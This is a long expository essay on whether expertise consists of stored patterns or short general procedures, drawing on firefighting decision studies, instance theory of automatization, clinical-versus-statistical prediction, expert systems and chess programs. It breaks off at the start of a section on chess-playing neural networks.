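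The officers rarely thought they had chosen anything. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts Klein's first interview, with a fire chief who said he never made decisions and simply followed protocol, then admitted nobody had written it down. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have done or suggested something themselves. This way they identified 156 decision points in 32 incidents, counting one enormous fire at an oil pumping station as three incidents.

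| How the officer arrived at an action | Pumping-station fire (22 decision points) | All other incidents (134 decision points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared two or more options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Worked out a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

Officers acted on recognition at 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%, and compared options at 18, just under 12%. The comparisons were simple. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use the remaining side rails or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

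The pumping-station fire shows what happens when firefighters have no stored patterns that fit. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter and sent up a wall of flames over 50 feet high. The local crews had never seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to decide what to do and took the third off to plan. The commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". They eventually called in consultants who had dealt with fires of this size and saw at once what was needed. The fire took a week to contain.

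Of the 29 decisions that did not rest on recognition, 12 came from the pumping-station fire and 17 from elsewhere. ShadowBox Training, which teaches recognition-based decision-making, reports 117 such decisions out of 134 and says that most of the rest came from the pumping-station fire, but the 134 already exclude that fire.

### Recognise, imagine, act

In Klein and colleagues' *recognition-primed decision* model, an experienced commander sees a situation as typical of a kind he knows. According to *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995), this tells him which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and which action is typical. In the simplest variant, he then acts. In a second, the evidence violates his expectations, so he has to find a new explanation. In a third, he is unsure about the action and tests it by imagining the result.

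A fire in a four-storey apartment building shows the first two variants. A captain answered a call about a fire in the basement. He saw no smoke or flames from the street and expected a small trash fire, so he went down to look. He did not think of evacuating the building.

In the basement he found the laundry chute in flames. He now recognised a fire climbing a vertical shaft, and the standard response is to attack such a fire from above. Because the call had come quickly and his crew had arrived quickly, he expected the flames to have got no further than the second floor, and he planned to send a hose there. His goal was still to put the fire out.

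Over the next few minutes, his crews reported that the fire had passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. He walked round to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute, hit the ceiling and spread along the corridor. His goal changed from putting out the fire to evacuating the building. The front stairs, which had not mattered before, were now the escape route, and he called for more crews to protect them and search the building. They got about 20 people out and contained the fire in about an hour.

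A commander can recognise a situation quickly, act on it with confidence and be mistaken. The captain never weighed one plan against another, but his first reading of the fire was wrong. Klein and colleagues describe his early attempts to correct it as too little and too late.

Expectations are useful even when an officer cannot explain what has gone wrong. In another incident, a captain was spraying water on flames at the back of a house, but the room did not cool down and was strangely quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing what was wrong, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not match in the way they normally do.

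The clearest example of the third variant is a rescue. A woman had fallen from a highway overpass and was lying face down, barely conscious, across the metal supports of a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out to hold her, and their lieutenant took less than a minute to work out how to secure her. He first considered the standard harness, which fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his men, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem. He thought of other ways to use the strap, but they were all too complicated to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It goes on from behind and has one buckle, so he sent for it.

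The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slid through it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder just below caught her. A rope tied round her wrists would have worked, but the lieutenant only thought of it afterwards, because rescuers no longer regard rope as a main tool. He failed to recall the best option from his library of patterns, and he didn't consider the belt's size when he mentally simulated using it.

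In the terms of the chess debate, the library supplies the recognised situation and what comes with it, including the order in which options come to mind. The expert then simulates an option by imagining carrying it out, and accepts it, repairs it, or rejects it and takes the next. Klein and colleagues compare this to de Groot's grandmasters exploring a favourite move more and more deeply. The procedure is short and works on any option, but it needs a great deal of knowledge about how fires spread and how belts fit.

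### What do the commanders store?

Klein and colleagues expected commanders to reason from particular past fires and asked them about this, but found only three cases. In one, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back. The researchers suggest that an officer who has been to hundreds of house fires no longer remembers each one separately, and that the fires merge in memory into a *prototype*, a general picture of a typical house fire that still includes details where they matter.

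This is plausible, but interviews can't establish it. An officer might respond to a room because it resembles one particular room from years ago, without noticing the resemblance.

The researchers also looked for "if X, do Y" rules that a complete novice could safely follow, and found none. The rule "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" works only for someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. One sign is that the roof feels spongy underfoot, but all roofs feel spongy to beginners, and an officer learns the difference only by walking on many firm and spongy roofs. So a commander's actions may be few and easy to state, while most of his skill lies in recognising when each one applies. Chess players similarly recognise specific patterns that lead to general plans.

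### How good is the evidence?

The percentages come from stories that officers told after the event, and the people who coded the stories also invented the model. Klein and colleagues say that identifying the decision points was largely a matter of inference. Coding took three to seven hours per incident, and they did not formally check whether two coders would agree. Their table contains 18 comparisons between options, but elsewhere they report only 16. The difference is too small to matter for the main result, but it suggests that some cases were hard to classify.

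Bias in favour of the model is less likely because the researchers had expected something different. Their interviewers first asked questions designed to bring out rules and comparisons, and turned to other explanations only when those failed. The officers insisted they had not considered alternatives, even when the interviewers suggested some. The incidents chosen were also difficult, which should have led to more deliberation than routine ones.

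The 81% figure depends on what counts as a decision. If a decision point is any moment when a novice might have acted differently, many will be moments when an expert sees nothing to decide. Counting only moments when somebody was in doubt would exclude most of these, and decisions made by comparing options would then make up a much larger share. The figure also relies on officers' memories, and an officer who considered and dismissed an alternative within half a second might well have forgotten it by the time of the interview.

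The researchers did not try to measure whether the decisions were good. They presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Klein later examined 25 decisions labelled as poor and found that the most common cause was lack of experience. Less often, people lacked timely information, or they explained away one warning sign after another and held on to a mistaken view. These findings fit the model, but we can't tell how much experience helps without also counting the good decisions that inexperienced people made.

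### Is the first option the best one?

According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most important claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. This claim is easier to test than the interview accounts, because an experimenter can record options in the order people think of them and have someone rate them.

*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) compared the first moves that players thought of with all the legal moves in the same positions, and found that the first moves were much better. This rules out the idea that people generate options at random and then reject the bad ones. But most legal moves in chess are bad, so a player's first idea can easily be better than the average legal move and still be worse than their second idea.

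Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, tested the stronger claim with handball players. They proposed that in familiar situations people think of their better options first, stop after a few and usually choose the first. Players watched a filmed attack that stopped at a critical moment, said at once what they would do, listed other options and then picked the one they thought best. Their final choice was their first option more than 60% of the time, and players whose strategies produced fewer options made better and more consistent decisions. One reason may be that players who keep looking after finding a good option only add worse ones to choose from.

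In *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues followed 73 children aged 6 to 13 and found that, like experts, they produced a few options in a soccer task, with the better ones first. So people can come up with sensible options in a sensible order with far less than 23 years of experience, at least when the situation is familiar.

In chess, however, only highly skilled players' first ideas seem to be better than their later ones. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave 34 players four positions. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 more to list other candidates and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters rated the moves on a five-point scale with the help of a chess program. The first move was significantly better than the second and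 third among the ten masters, whose Elo ratings averaged 2506, but not among the weaker players.

Extra time improved the weaker players' moves but not the masters'. However, this difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and ten masters are too few to show that thinking longer doesn't help them. The masters also listed slightly more candidate moves than the others, about 3.6 against 2.8 for the weakest group. That difference wasn't significant either, but it doesn't support the idea that experts need fewer options.

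In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 92 players, most of them well below master level. They found no significant difference in quality between the first moves players listed and later ones, and players chose the first move they had listed only 37% of the time. Raab and colleagues conclude that quick choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but in their table the average rating of experts' moves rises from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it. Stronger players again tended to list more candidates, especially in tactical positions.

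Handball and chess differ in ways that could explain these results. A handball player has a few sensible options, has tried each of them hundreds of times, and must choose within seconds. A chess position may contain a surprising move that a player can find only by calculating. A habit of trusting intuition is also hard to separate from skill. In *When to blink and when to think*, an experiment with 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the more intuitive players, and they may have trusted their first ideas because those ideas were good.

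### When is intuition worth trusting?

Klein had spent years studying experts whose intuitions worked, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying intuitions that fail. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen or what to do, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

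An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players, for example, can't know the next card, but the odds are stable, so a player who sees thousands of hands can learn them.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Fires follow the laws of physics, and feedback can be fast. If a hose is hitting the source of a fire, the smoke turns white within 30 to 60 seconds. One commander at a burning plastics factory watched for this change, did not see it, and realised that the fire must be deeper inside. But even firefighters get limited feedback about strategy, because a commander who saves half a building never finds out whether another plan would have saved all of it.

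Kahneman and Klein drew on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who had found real skill in test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. In several of the fields where he found poor performance, simple formulas predict better than the professionals do.

Either condition can fail without the other. A stockbroker gets feedback every day as prices change, but the information available to him is of very little use in predicting them. Shadows on a scan are reliably related to diseases, but a radiologist may never hear that a scan he called clear contained an early tumour. Some decisions are also too rare to learn from. ShadowBox Training recalls an argument in which the economist Richard Thaler accepted that people might learn to buy groceries well, because they do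 it every week, but not to choose a spouse or plan for retirement.

Professionals can build up a large library of patterns in any of these settings. A stockbroker with 20 years' experience may recognise patterns instantly and feel as sure as a fire commander, so Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as a sign that an intuition is right. Their conditions concern whether the library is any good. The recognition-primed model describes how people use it, so evidence that a profession relies on recognition doesn't show that it should.

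### Diagnosis by resemblance

Doctors can draw on both their memories of earlier patients and a science that explains why diseases cause their symptoms. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues observed doctors as they examined actors playing patients. The doctors thought of a few possible diagnoses very early and then gathered evidence to decide among them. Better and worse doctors used much the same method but differed in their knowledge of the disease. A doctor who did well on one case often did badly on another, which we wouldn't expect if diagnosis were a general skill.

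Unlike most of the fire commanders, these doctors usually considered several possible diagnoses at once. They came up with the possibilities by recognition but didn't rely on it for the final decision. They had more time than the commanders, and a wrong diagnosis often comes from stopping at the first one that fits.

Lee Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen (1991) tested whether individual cases influence diagnosis. They showed doctors photographs of skin disorders and later asked them to diagnose new ones. The doctors did better if they had earlier seen a similar-looking example of the same disorder than if they had seen one that looked different. If the doctors had relied only on a general rule for the disorder, or on a prototype merged from many cases, it should have made little difference which example they had seen. Unlike the fireground interviews, this experiment does not depend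 on people knowing what influenced them. Diagnosing skin disorders is especially visual, though, and resemblance may matter less in diagnosing, say, a hormone problem from blood tests.

Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt (1992) had students and doctors think aloud about a case, and found that experienced doctors referred to the underlying biology less often than advanced students did. They proposed that doctors gradually condense long causal explanations into short clinical concepts. A student might reason step by step from bacteria in the blood to fever and low blood pressure, while a doctor thinks of sepsis. The doctor can still go back to the full explanation if the case is odd.

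If that is right, some of a doctor's stored patterns are the results of reasoning. Causal knowledge may also help doctors retain the patterns they have stored. Nicole Woods and colleagues taught students some diseases either as lists of symptoms or with an explanation of why the symptoms occur. Both groups diagnosed about equally well at first, but after a week the students who had learned the explanations did better.

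### Expertise written down as rules

Starting in the 1970s, engineers tried to copy expertise into computers by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as condition-action rules. They called these programs *expert systems*. An early one, MYCIN, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics. In a test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford doctors.

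MYCIN's rules were enough for choosing a drug, but when William Clancey tried to build a tutoring program from them, he found them poor for teaching because they left out the reasons. One rule was not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the program contained nothing about teeth. Without the reason, a program cannot work out when to break the rule, as a doctor who knows the reason might do to save a child's life.

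The best-known commercial system was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered computers as collections of parts, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts should fit together. McDermott reported that it needed very little search, because at each step it had enough information about the parts and their constraints to recognise what to do next. Klein's commanders worked in a similar way, but XCON used facts from a parts catalogue rather than physical cues such as how a roof feels.

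XCON had about 750 rules when the company began using it in 1980, more than 3,000 about four years later, and about 6,200 by 1987. Much of this growth came from new products, each with its own parts and exceptions. By 1987 the engineers were changing about half the rules every year.

Changing the rules became increasingly difficult because they were not independent. When several applied at once, the program picked one using general principles, such as preferring the rule with the more specific condition. Programmers had come to rely on these principles to keep steps in the right order. A new rule could therefore take precedence over an old one and disrupt a sequence that no single rule described. The engineers then rewrote XCON using a method called RIME, which stated the order of the steps explicitly and kept it separate from facts about the parts.

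The engineers had mixed a fairly small procedure with a large library, and the rewrite separated them. A count of the rules in the old version would have included both. The thousands of rules show how much detailed knowledge the job required, at least when engineers wrote it as rules, but they are weak evidence about how the company's human specialists stored it.

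## Why would practice build a library even where a rule exists?

Most adults know that 5 + 3 is 8 without counting, although counting on from 5 gives the same answer and the method works for any two numbers. They learned to count on first and learned the individual sums later. So people can build a library even for a task that has a short general solution.

Logan (1988) argues in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* that people can't help building a library, because paying attention to something is enough both to store it in memory and to bring back what was stored with it before. Each time a child works out 5 + 3, she stores a separate record of the problem and its answer, which Logan calls an *instance*. When she next meets the problem, she starts counting and remembering at the same time, and gives whichever answer she gets first. Counting takes as long as before, but remembering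 gets faster as the instances accumulate.

### The fastest of many memories

Suppose the time *T* needed to retrieve one instance varies at random, and the chance that it takes longer than *t* is

P(*T* > *t*) = exp(−(*t*/*a*)^*k*)

This is the Weibull distribution. The constant *a* sets the scale of the times and *k* sets the shape of the distribution, which looks much like a bell curve when *k* is about 5. If a person has stored *n* instances and retrieves them independently, she is still waiting at time *t* only if all *n* take longer than *t*. The chance of that is the single chance multiplied by itself *n* times:

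[exp(−(*t*/*a*)^*k*)]^*n* = exp(−*n*(*t*/*a*)^*k*) = exp(−(*t* / (*a* × *n*^(−1/*k*)))^*k*)

The result is the same distribution with *a* replaced by *a* × *n*^(−1/*k*), so the expected time of the fastest retrieval is multiplied by *n*^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 2, 100 instances make retrieval ten times faster, because 100^(−1/2) is 1/10. The gains slow as instances accumulate, because each halving of the time takes four times as many instances. The first halving takes 4 instances, the second 16 and the third 64. The speedup also depends heavily on the shape parameter *k*. With *k* = 1, 100 instances make retrieval 100 times faster, and with *k* = 5 only about 2.5 times.

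Practice doesn't shorten the time a person needs to see the problem and press a key. If those steps take 400 milliseconds and the first retrieval takes 2,000, then 100 instances with *k* = 2 reduce retrieval to 200 milliseconds and the whole response from 2,400 milliseconds to 600.

Psychologists had already found that practice speeds people up in roughly this way, in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. They called the pattern the *power law of practice* because the time that practice can remove shrinks as a power of the number of trials. Other theories also predicted this pattern, but Logan added the prediction that the spread of a person's times (the standard deviation) should shrink by the same power as the average, because the whole distribution contracts.

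As stored instances accumulate, memory usually produces an answer before even a good rule does, because many retrievals that are slow on average will usually include a quick one. In the simplest version of the theory, where *k* = 1 and the rule takes as long on average as retrieving one instance, the chance that the rule finishes first is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of stored instances. With nine instances, the chance is one in ten. Logan also simulated races with more realistic times, including some in which the rule was on average faster than a single retrieval. Across all of these, the rule finished first 21% of the time by the 16th presentation of a problem and 16% by the 32nd.

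### Counting through the alphabet

Logan used *alphabet arithmetic* to watch adults move from counting to remembering. People see an equation such as E + 5 = K and decide whether it is true. At first they count five letters on from E, reach J and answer "false". Each letter they count takes 400 to 500 milliseconds, on top of about a second for everything else.

Logan trained people on ten letters, each combined with the numbers 2 to 5 in a true and a false equation, for a total of 80 problems. They saw every problem 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. Faster counting could also have explained this, so in a 13th session Logan gave them problems with ten letters from the other half of the alphabet. Each extra counting step again took about 400 milliseconds. Practice had done little to speed up their counting, and they had mostly learned the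 answers to the 80 problems.

Other tasks show a similar change. In *Attaining Automaticity in the Visual Numerosity Task is Not Automatic*, people said how many dots were in a picture, from 6 to 11. More dots took longer at first, but after enough repetitions people recognised each picture and the number of dots stopped affecting how long they took. In *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading*, 137 children did a paper-and-pencil task with 20 repetitions. When the items changed, the children slowed down substantially, but not quite to their original speed, so they had probably also learned something that carried over to new items.

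People sometimes build the library on purpose. Many of Logan's subjects memorised the problems that added 5 because they were the hardest. Logan tried the experiment himself and remembered G + 5 = L from his initials. On these problems, learning sped up abruptly after about 24 presentations. Logan acknowledged that a race between an unchanging rule and steadily accumulating instances doesn't predict this abrupt change.

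It is harder to show that people keep a separate record of each encounter, since a single memory that grows stronger would also make them faster. Logan showed people strings of letters and asked either whether each was a word or whether it could be pronounced. In the clearer of his two comparisons, people who alternated between the questions gained less speed than people who always answered the same one. But both groups were equally good at estimating how often they had seen each string, which suggests that those who alternated had stored encounters that didn't help them answer. Logan allows that people might have both kinds of memory, but he thinks separate records alone are the simpler explanation.

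### Is it really a race?

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees that people move from calculating to remembering but denies that they do both at once. In his model, a person chooses one method at the start of each trial, and practice strengthens a single memory for each problem.

He tested this with an invented operation. To work out 4 # 17, one subtracts 4 from 17, adds 1 to get 14, and adds that to 17, which gives 31. Eighteen students practised 12 problems 90 times each. Half the problems were like this one. The other half gave the result and left out the second number, and students needed a four-step rule to find it. On a third of the trials, the students reported after answering whether they had calculated or remembered the answer. By about the 60th repetition they were remembering almost every answer. Their response times fell from around 13 seconds to 1.2 seconds. The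 times for calculated answers followed one power law and the times for remembered answers followed another, but the combined times did not follow a power law.

Rickard also repeated the alphabet experiment with the numbers 3, 5 and 7. People switched from counting to remembering after about the same number of repetitions for all three numbers. If counting and remembering were racing, remembering should have taken over sooner on the problems with 7, where counting is slowest. However, Rickard describes an experiment by Compton and Logan in which people said they had counted and remembered at the same time on 24% of problems. These reports fit a race, but people may not be able to tell whether they did both at once or switched quickly between them.

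A second objection concerns the power law. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to thousands of learning records and found that an exponential curve usually described one person's progress better than a power curve. Each trial removes the same fraction of the time still to be saved on an exponential curve, while on a power curve that fraction shrinks with practice.

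Averaging can turn the first kind of curve into something like the second. Suppose two learners each have 1,000 milliseconds to save. One halves what remains every 5 trials and the other every 50. Over the first 10 trials, their average falls from 1,000 to about 560, a drop of 44%. Between trials 50 and 60, it falls from about 250 to 218, a drop of 13%. The average improves more slowly even though neither person's learning rate has changed, because the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain and almost all further improvement comes from the slow one.

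*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) makes a further correction by adding a delay at the start of the curve, because people sometimes take a while to start improving. An exponential curve with this delay fitted best in most of the tasks examined. That counts against the exact mathematics of the instance theory, which requires a power law once memory has taken over. It counts much less against the claim that people end up with stored answers, because the best evidence for that claim is how badly they do on new problems. Practice hardly helped Rickard's students even when he just turned a familiar problem round and asked them to fill in the blank in 4 # __ = 31.

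The shift to memory may not be universal, though. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* argues that for very small additions, such as 2 + 3, practised people may still count, but too quickly to notice. Their reports that they "just knew" the answer therefore can't show whether they counted or remembered. In alphabet arithmetic, people respond slowly to untrained letters, which rules out a general skill of fast counting. Small sums can't be tested this way because schoolchildren eventually practise all of them.

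### Storage suits people

Logan's theory explains how a library can build up without effort. People also benefit from using one, because the brain is slow at doing things one after another. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that a neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture in about half a second. That leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row, so the brain must make a very large number of comparisons at once.

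Deliberate calculation makes little use of this ability. *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity* describes *controlled processing* as deliberate, dependent on attention and limited by memory capacity, and *automatic processing* as free of those capacity limits. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, drew the same distinction between searching a display deliberately and detecting a learned target automatically. Counting through the alphabet also loads working memory, because a person has to track both the letter and the count.

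By a rough calculation, memorising an answer can save time after only a few uses. At 450 milliseconds a step, solving a problem by counting five letters takes 1,000 + 5 × 450 = 3,250 milliseconds. If remembering the answer takes 1,000 milliseconds, it saves 2.25 seconds each time. Even if memorising it took 8 seconds, as Gobet and Simon assume for a chess chunk, a person would have saved time overall by the fourth use. A computer that counts five letters in a tiny fraction of a second would save almost no time by storing the answers.

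Printed tables of logarithms show the same trade-off. Engineers relied on them for centuries, even though short rules for calculating logarithms existed, because following those rules by hand takes a long time. People stopped using the tables when pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s.

A library of answers is useful only when problems recur. *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) compares Logan's theory with accounts in which practice speeds up general rules. It describes an experiment in which people practised either working out what a piece of LISP code does or writing LISP code to get a given result. People were much better at the task they had practised. But a narrow skill need not consist of stored answers, since a rule for reading code also applies to code a programmer has never seen. In chess, a whole middlegame position almost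 never recurs, so a player who stored only complete positions would rarely find one useful, but parts of positions, such as castled kings and pawn chains, recur in game after game.

### Formulas against clinicians

If people build libraries because they find calculation hard, then a task may have a much shorter solution even when experts rely heavily on experience to do it. Psychologists have tested this many times by comparing experts with simple formulas.

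Lewis Goldberg published a clear example in 1965. Clinical psychologists often used a patient's scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, to decide whether the patient was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg's formula adds the scores on three scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. On 861 patients, it agreed with the hospital diagnosis 70% of the time. The 29 human judges, some of them experienced clinicians, averaged 62%, and the best managed 67%. Some of the judges then practised on thousands more score profiles with immediate feedback, but none of them matched the formula.

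Paul Meehl had reported the general pattern in 1954, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime, and the clinicians were clearly better in at most one. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were about equally accurate, but even there the formula was a far shorter solution than the expert's.

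Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. In one of his examples, judges predicted students' grades from ten pieces of information, and their predictions correlated at 0.33 with the actual grades. Dawes then put the ten measures on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, and the total correlated at 0.60. Equal weights work well when we know whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction and the measures overlap, because a mistake in one weight then makes little difference.

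Dawes also described formulas that imitate a judge. Researchers fitted weights to a judge's own predictions, without using the students' real grades, and then used those weights to make the predictions instead. The average correlation with the real grades rose from 0.33 to 0.50. A person gives somewhat different weights to the same facts from one case to the next, and the formula removes that inconsistency. About ten weights were enough to capture the useful part of the judges' method, whatever else they drew on.

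These are mostly fields where professionals get slow or unclear feedback, so their libraries may be poor, and a formula that beats them might not beat good ones. Nobody has replaced a fire commander with a formula that adds up five scores. The formulas also depend on earlier work. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan remarked that the trick is to decide which variables to look at and then to know how to add. Goldberg needed hundreds of diagnosed patients to choose and test his formula, and a questionnaire with more than 500 items to supply the scores.

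Experts may still have to supply those numbers. Hillel Einhorn (1972) studied three pathologists who examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated nine features of each sample, and judged how severe the disease was overall. Their overall judgements did not predict how long patients lived, but a statistical combination of their ratings did. The pathologists had learned to see features that meant nothing to a layman, presumably through pattern recognition. The short formula replaced only their method of combining those features into a judgement.

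In Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anybody who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise, but the formula has no variable for broken legs. Adding a variable for every such accident would turn the formula into a library. However, experts who override formulas tend to see too many exceptions, and the comparisons show that they would usually have done better if they had followed the formula.

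### Master chess with very little chess knowledge

Chess provides a more direct comparison, because programs and people do the same task and can be rated on the same scale. A traditional chess program has an *evaluation function*, which scores a position mainly by adding up the pieces (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), with smaller adjustments for where they stand. Its search procedure tries sequences of moves to a certain depth, scores the final positions, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move.

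With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking eight moves ahead (four for each side) would mean scoring 30^8, or about 656 billion positions. A method called *alpha-beta pruning* avoids most of this work without changing the answer. As soon as one reply shows that a move is worse than another the program has already examined, it stops looking at further replies. If it happens to examine the best moves first, then for *b* moves per turn and an even depth *d* it needs to score only

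*N* = 2 × *b*^(*d*/2) − 1

positions. For *b* = 30 and *d* = 8 that is about 1.6 million. A person who examined one position per second would need 450 hours for a single move. Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, examined around 160,000 positions per second and could do it in about ten seconds, though real programs never order the moves perfectly and need longer.

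In 1983 Belle became the first machine to earn a master's title in the United States. Thompson had also measured how much of its strength came from search by having versions that looked ahead to different depths play each other. Their estimated ratings rose from about 1235 at a depth of four moves to about 2328 at a depth of nine. Every version had the same chess knowledge, so the gain of nearly 1,100 points came from calculation alone. A human who improved that much would go from weak amateur to master and, according to the chunking theory, would learn tens of thousands of patterns along the way.

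Programs like this can be very small. Thomas Ahle's Sunfish has little more than 100 lines of code, and evaluates positions with one number for each kind of piece on each square, or 6 × 64 = 384 numbers. It plays at the level of a good club player. Stockfish's developers wrote its evaluation by hand until 2020, when they added a learned network. By then the program was already far stronger than any human.

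Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the most famous program but a less suitable example, because it also relied on stored knowledge. It examined over 100 million positions per second, but its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and grandmasters had prepared its opening moves. Its designers evidently found this knowledge useful even at that speed.

If we ignore computing time, an even shorter solution is a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game, which needs no evaluation function beyond win, draw and loss. It would fit on a page and play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search, since chess has something like 10^44 possible positions. The shortest way to play chess well therefore depends on how much calculation the player can do. A human master seldom considers more than a hundred or so positions before choosing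 a move. No one has found a short program that plays at master level while considering so few positions, and perhaps none exists.

### Physicists and their principles

Experts don't always store many particular cases. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems from a textbook by how similar the solutions would be, without solving them. The undergraduates had taken one course in mechanics.

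The undergraduates mostly grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with a block on a slope or those with a spring. The PhD students sorted by the principle that solves the problem. They might group a spring problem with a slope problem because both can be solved with the conservation of energy. Both groups made about the same number of piles, so the PhD students weren't just drawing finer distinctions.

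A second set of problems was designed to separate appearance from principle. Two problems might show nearly the same arrangement of blocks and pulleys, but the solver might have to find a force in one and, in the other, a speed that follows from conservation of energy. Beginners again tended to group the problems by the objects in them and the experienced physicist by the law, though only a few people took part in this test.

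The instructions asked about solutions, which may have encouraged the experts to think of principles. As we saw, strong chess players changed how they paired positions when the instructions changed. But the undergraduates had the same instructions and still sorted mostly by appearance. More seriously, Steven Wolf and colleagues (2012) found that the difference between experts and beginners in such experiments depends heavily on which problems they are given to sort. A physicist could also name the right principle when sorting a problem without having used it to work out how to start solving one.

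Even so, the physicists' knowledge is organised more like the geometry schemas described earlier than like a store of exact configurations. They still relied on recognition. When Chi and colleagues asked what had suggested a principle to them, the physicists mentioned features that the problem's text doesn't state, such as a comparison between a situation before and after some event. Their library links many situations to a handful of laws, and they use algebra to get from a law to a solution.

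Working from rules is practical in mechanics. A few laws cover most of the textbook, each takes only a few steps to apply, and writing the steps down reduces the load on working memory. Textbook problems also vary in their numbers and arrangements, so remembering the answer to one is of little use for the next. Chess players have no comparable set of laws for finding a good move in a few steps.

### What the size of a library measures

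One student in Rickard's experiment shows that whether practice builds a library can depend very little on the task itself. All 19 students learned the same rules and practised the same number of problems. The other 18 each stored 12 answers, but this student reported calculating almost every answer until the end, and apparently stored none that he used. He was among the fastest of the group at the beginning and the slowest at the end.

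The size of an expert's library therefore depends on the person's limits and training as well as on the task. It still sets an upper limit on what the task requires. If a master plays well with 50,000 chunks, a short search and a human brain to run them on, then master-level play needs no more than that. The shortest solution may be much smaller, as Goldberg's formula was, or smaller only for a machine that calculates much faster than a person, as Belle did. It may also be about the same size, as with vocabulary, because nobody can work out from a few principles that "dog" means a dog, however fast they calculate.

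## What has been found inside networks that play chess?

Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second to play like a master. Some neural networks play strong chess while examining only the position on the board. Such a network runs that position through a fixed number of layers and gives each possible move a probability. Its skill is in its weights, and could be a library of patterns, a procedure, or a mixture of the two.

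### What the networks learned from

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on it, learn only from games against themselves. During these games a search tries moves that the network suggests, and training pushes the network towards the moves that the search explored most. In competition Leela combines its network with a search, but researchers usually study the network alone. Jenner and colleagues report that the network without search reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

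In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a mixture of human and machine data. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess, then used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate every legal move in each position. The networks learned to predict these evaluations.

Maia and a chess language model by Adam Karvonen learned to predict the moves that people played. Ruoss and colleagues report that Maia was trained on 12 million human games. If training on human data makes networks rely heavily on patterns, the effect should be clearest in networks like these, but most of the detailed internal research is about Leela.

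### Too many positions to memorise

The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million weights and learned from 15.3 billion evaluations. Each evaluation falls into one of 128 bands, which takes 7 bits to record, so recording them all would take about 107 billion bits. The weights hold fewer than 9 billion bits, at 32 bits each, so the network could store the evaluations only by compressing them more than twelvefold.

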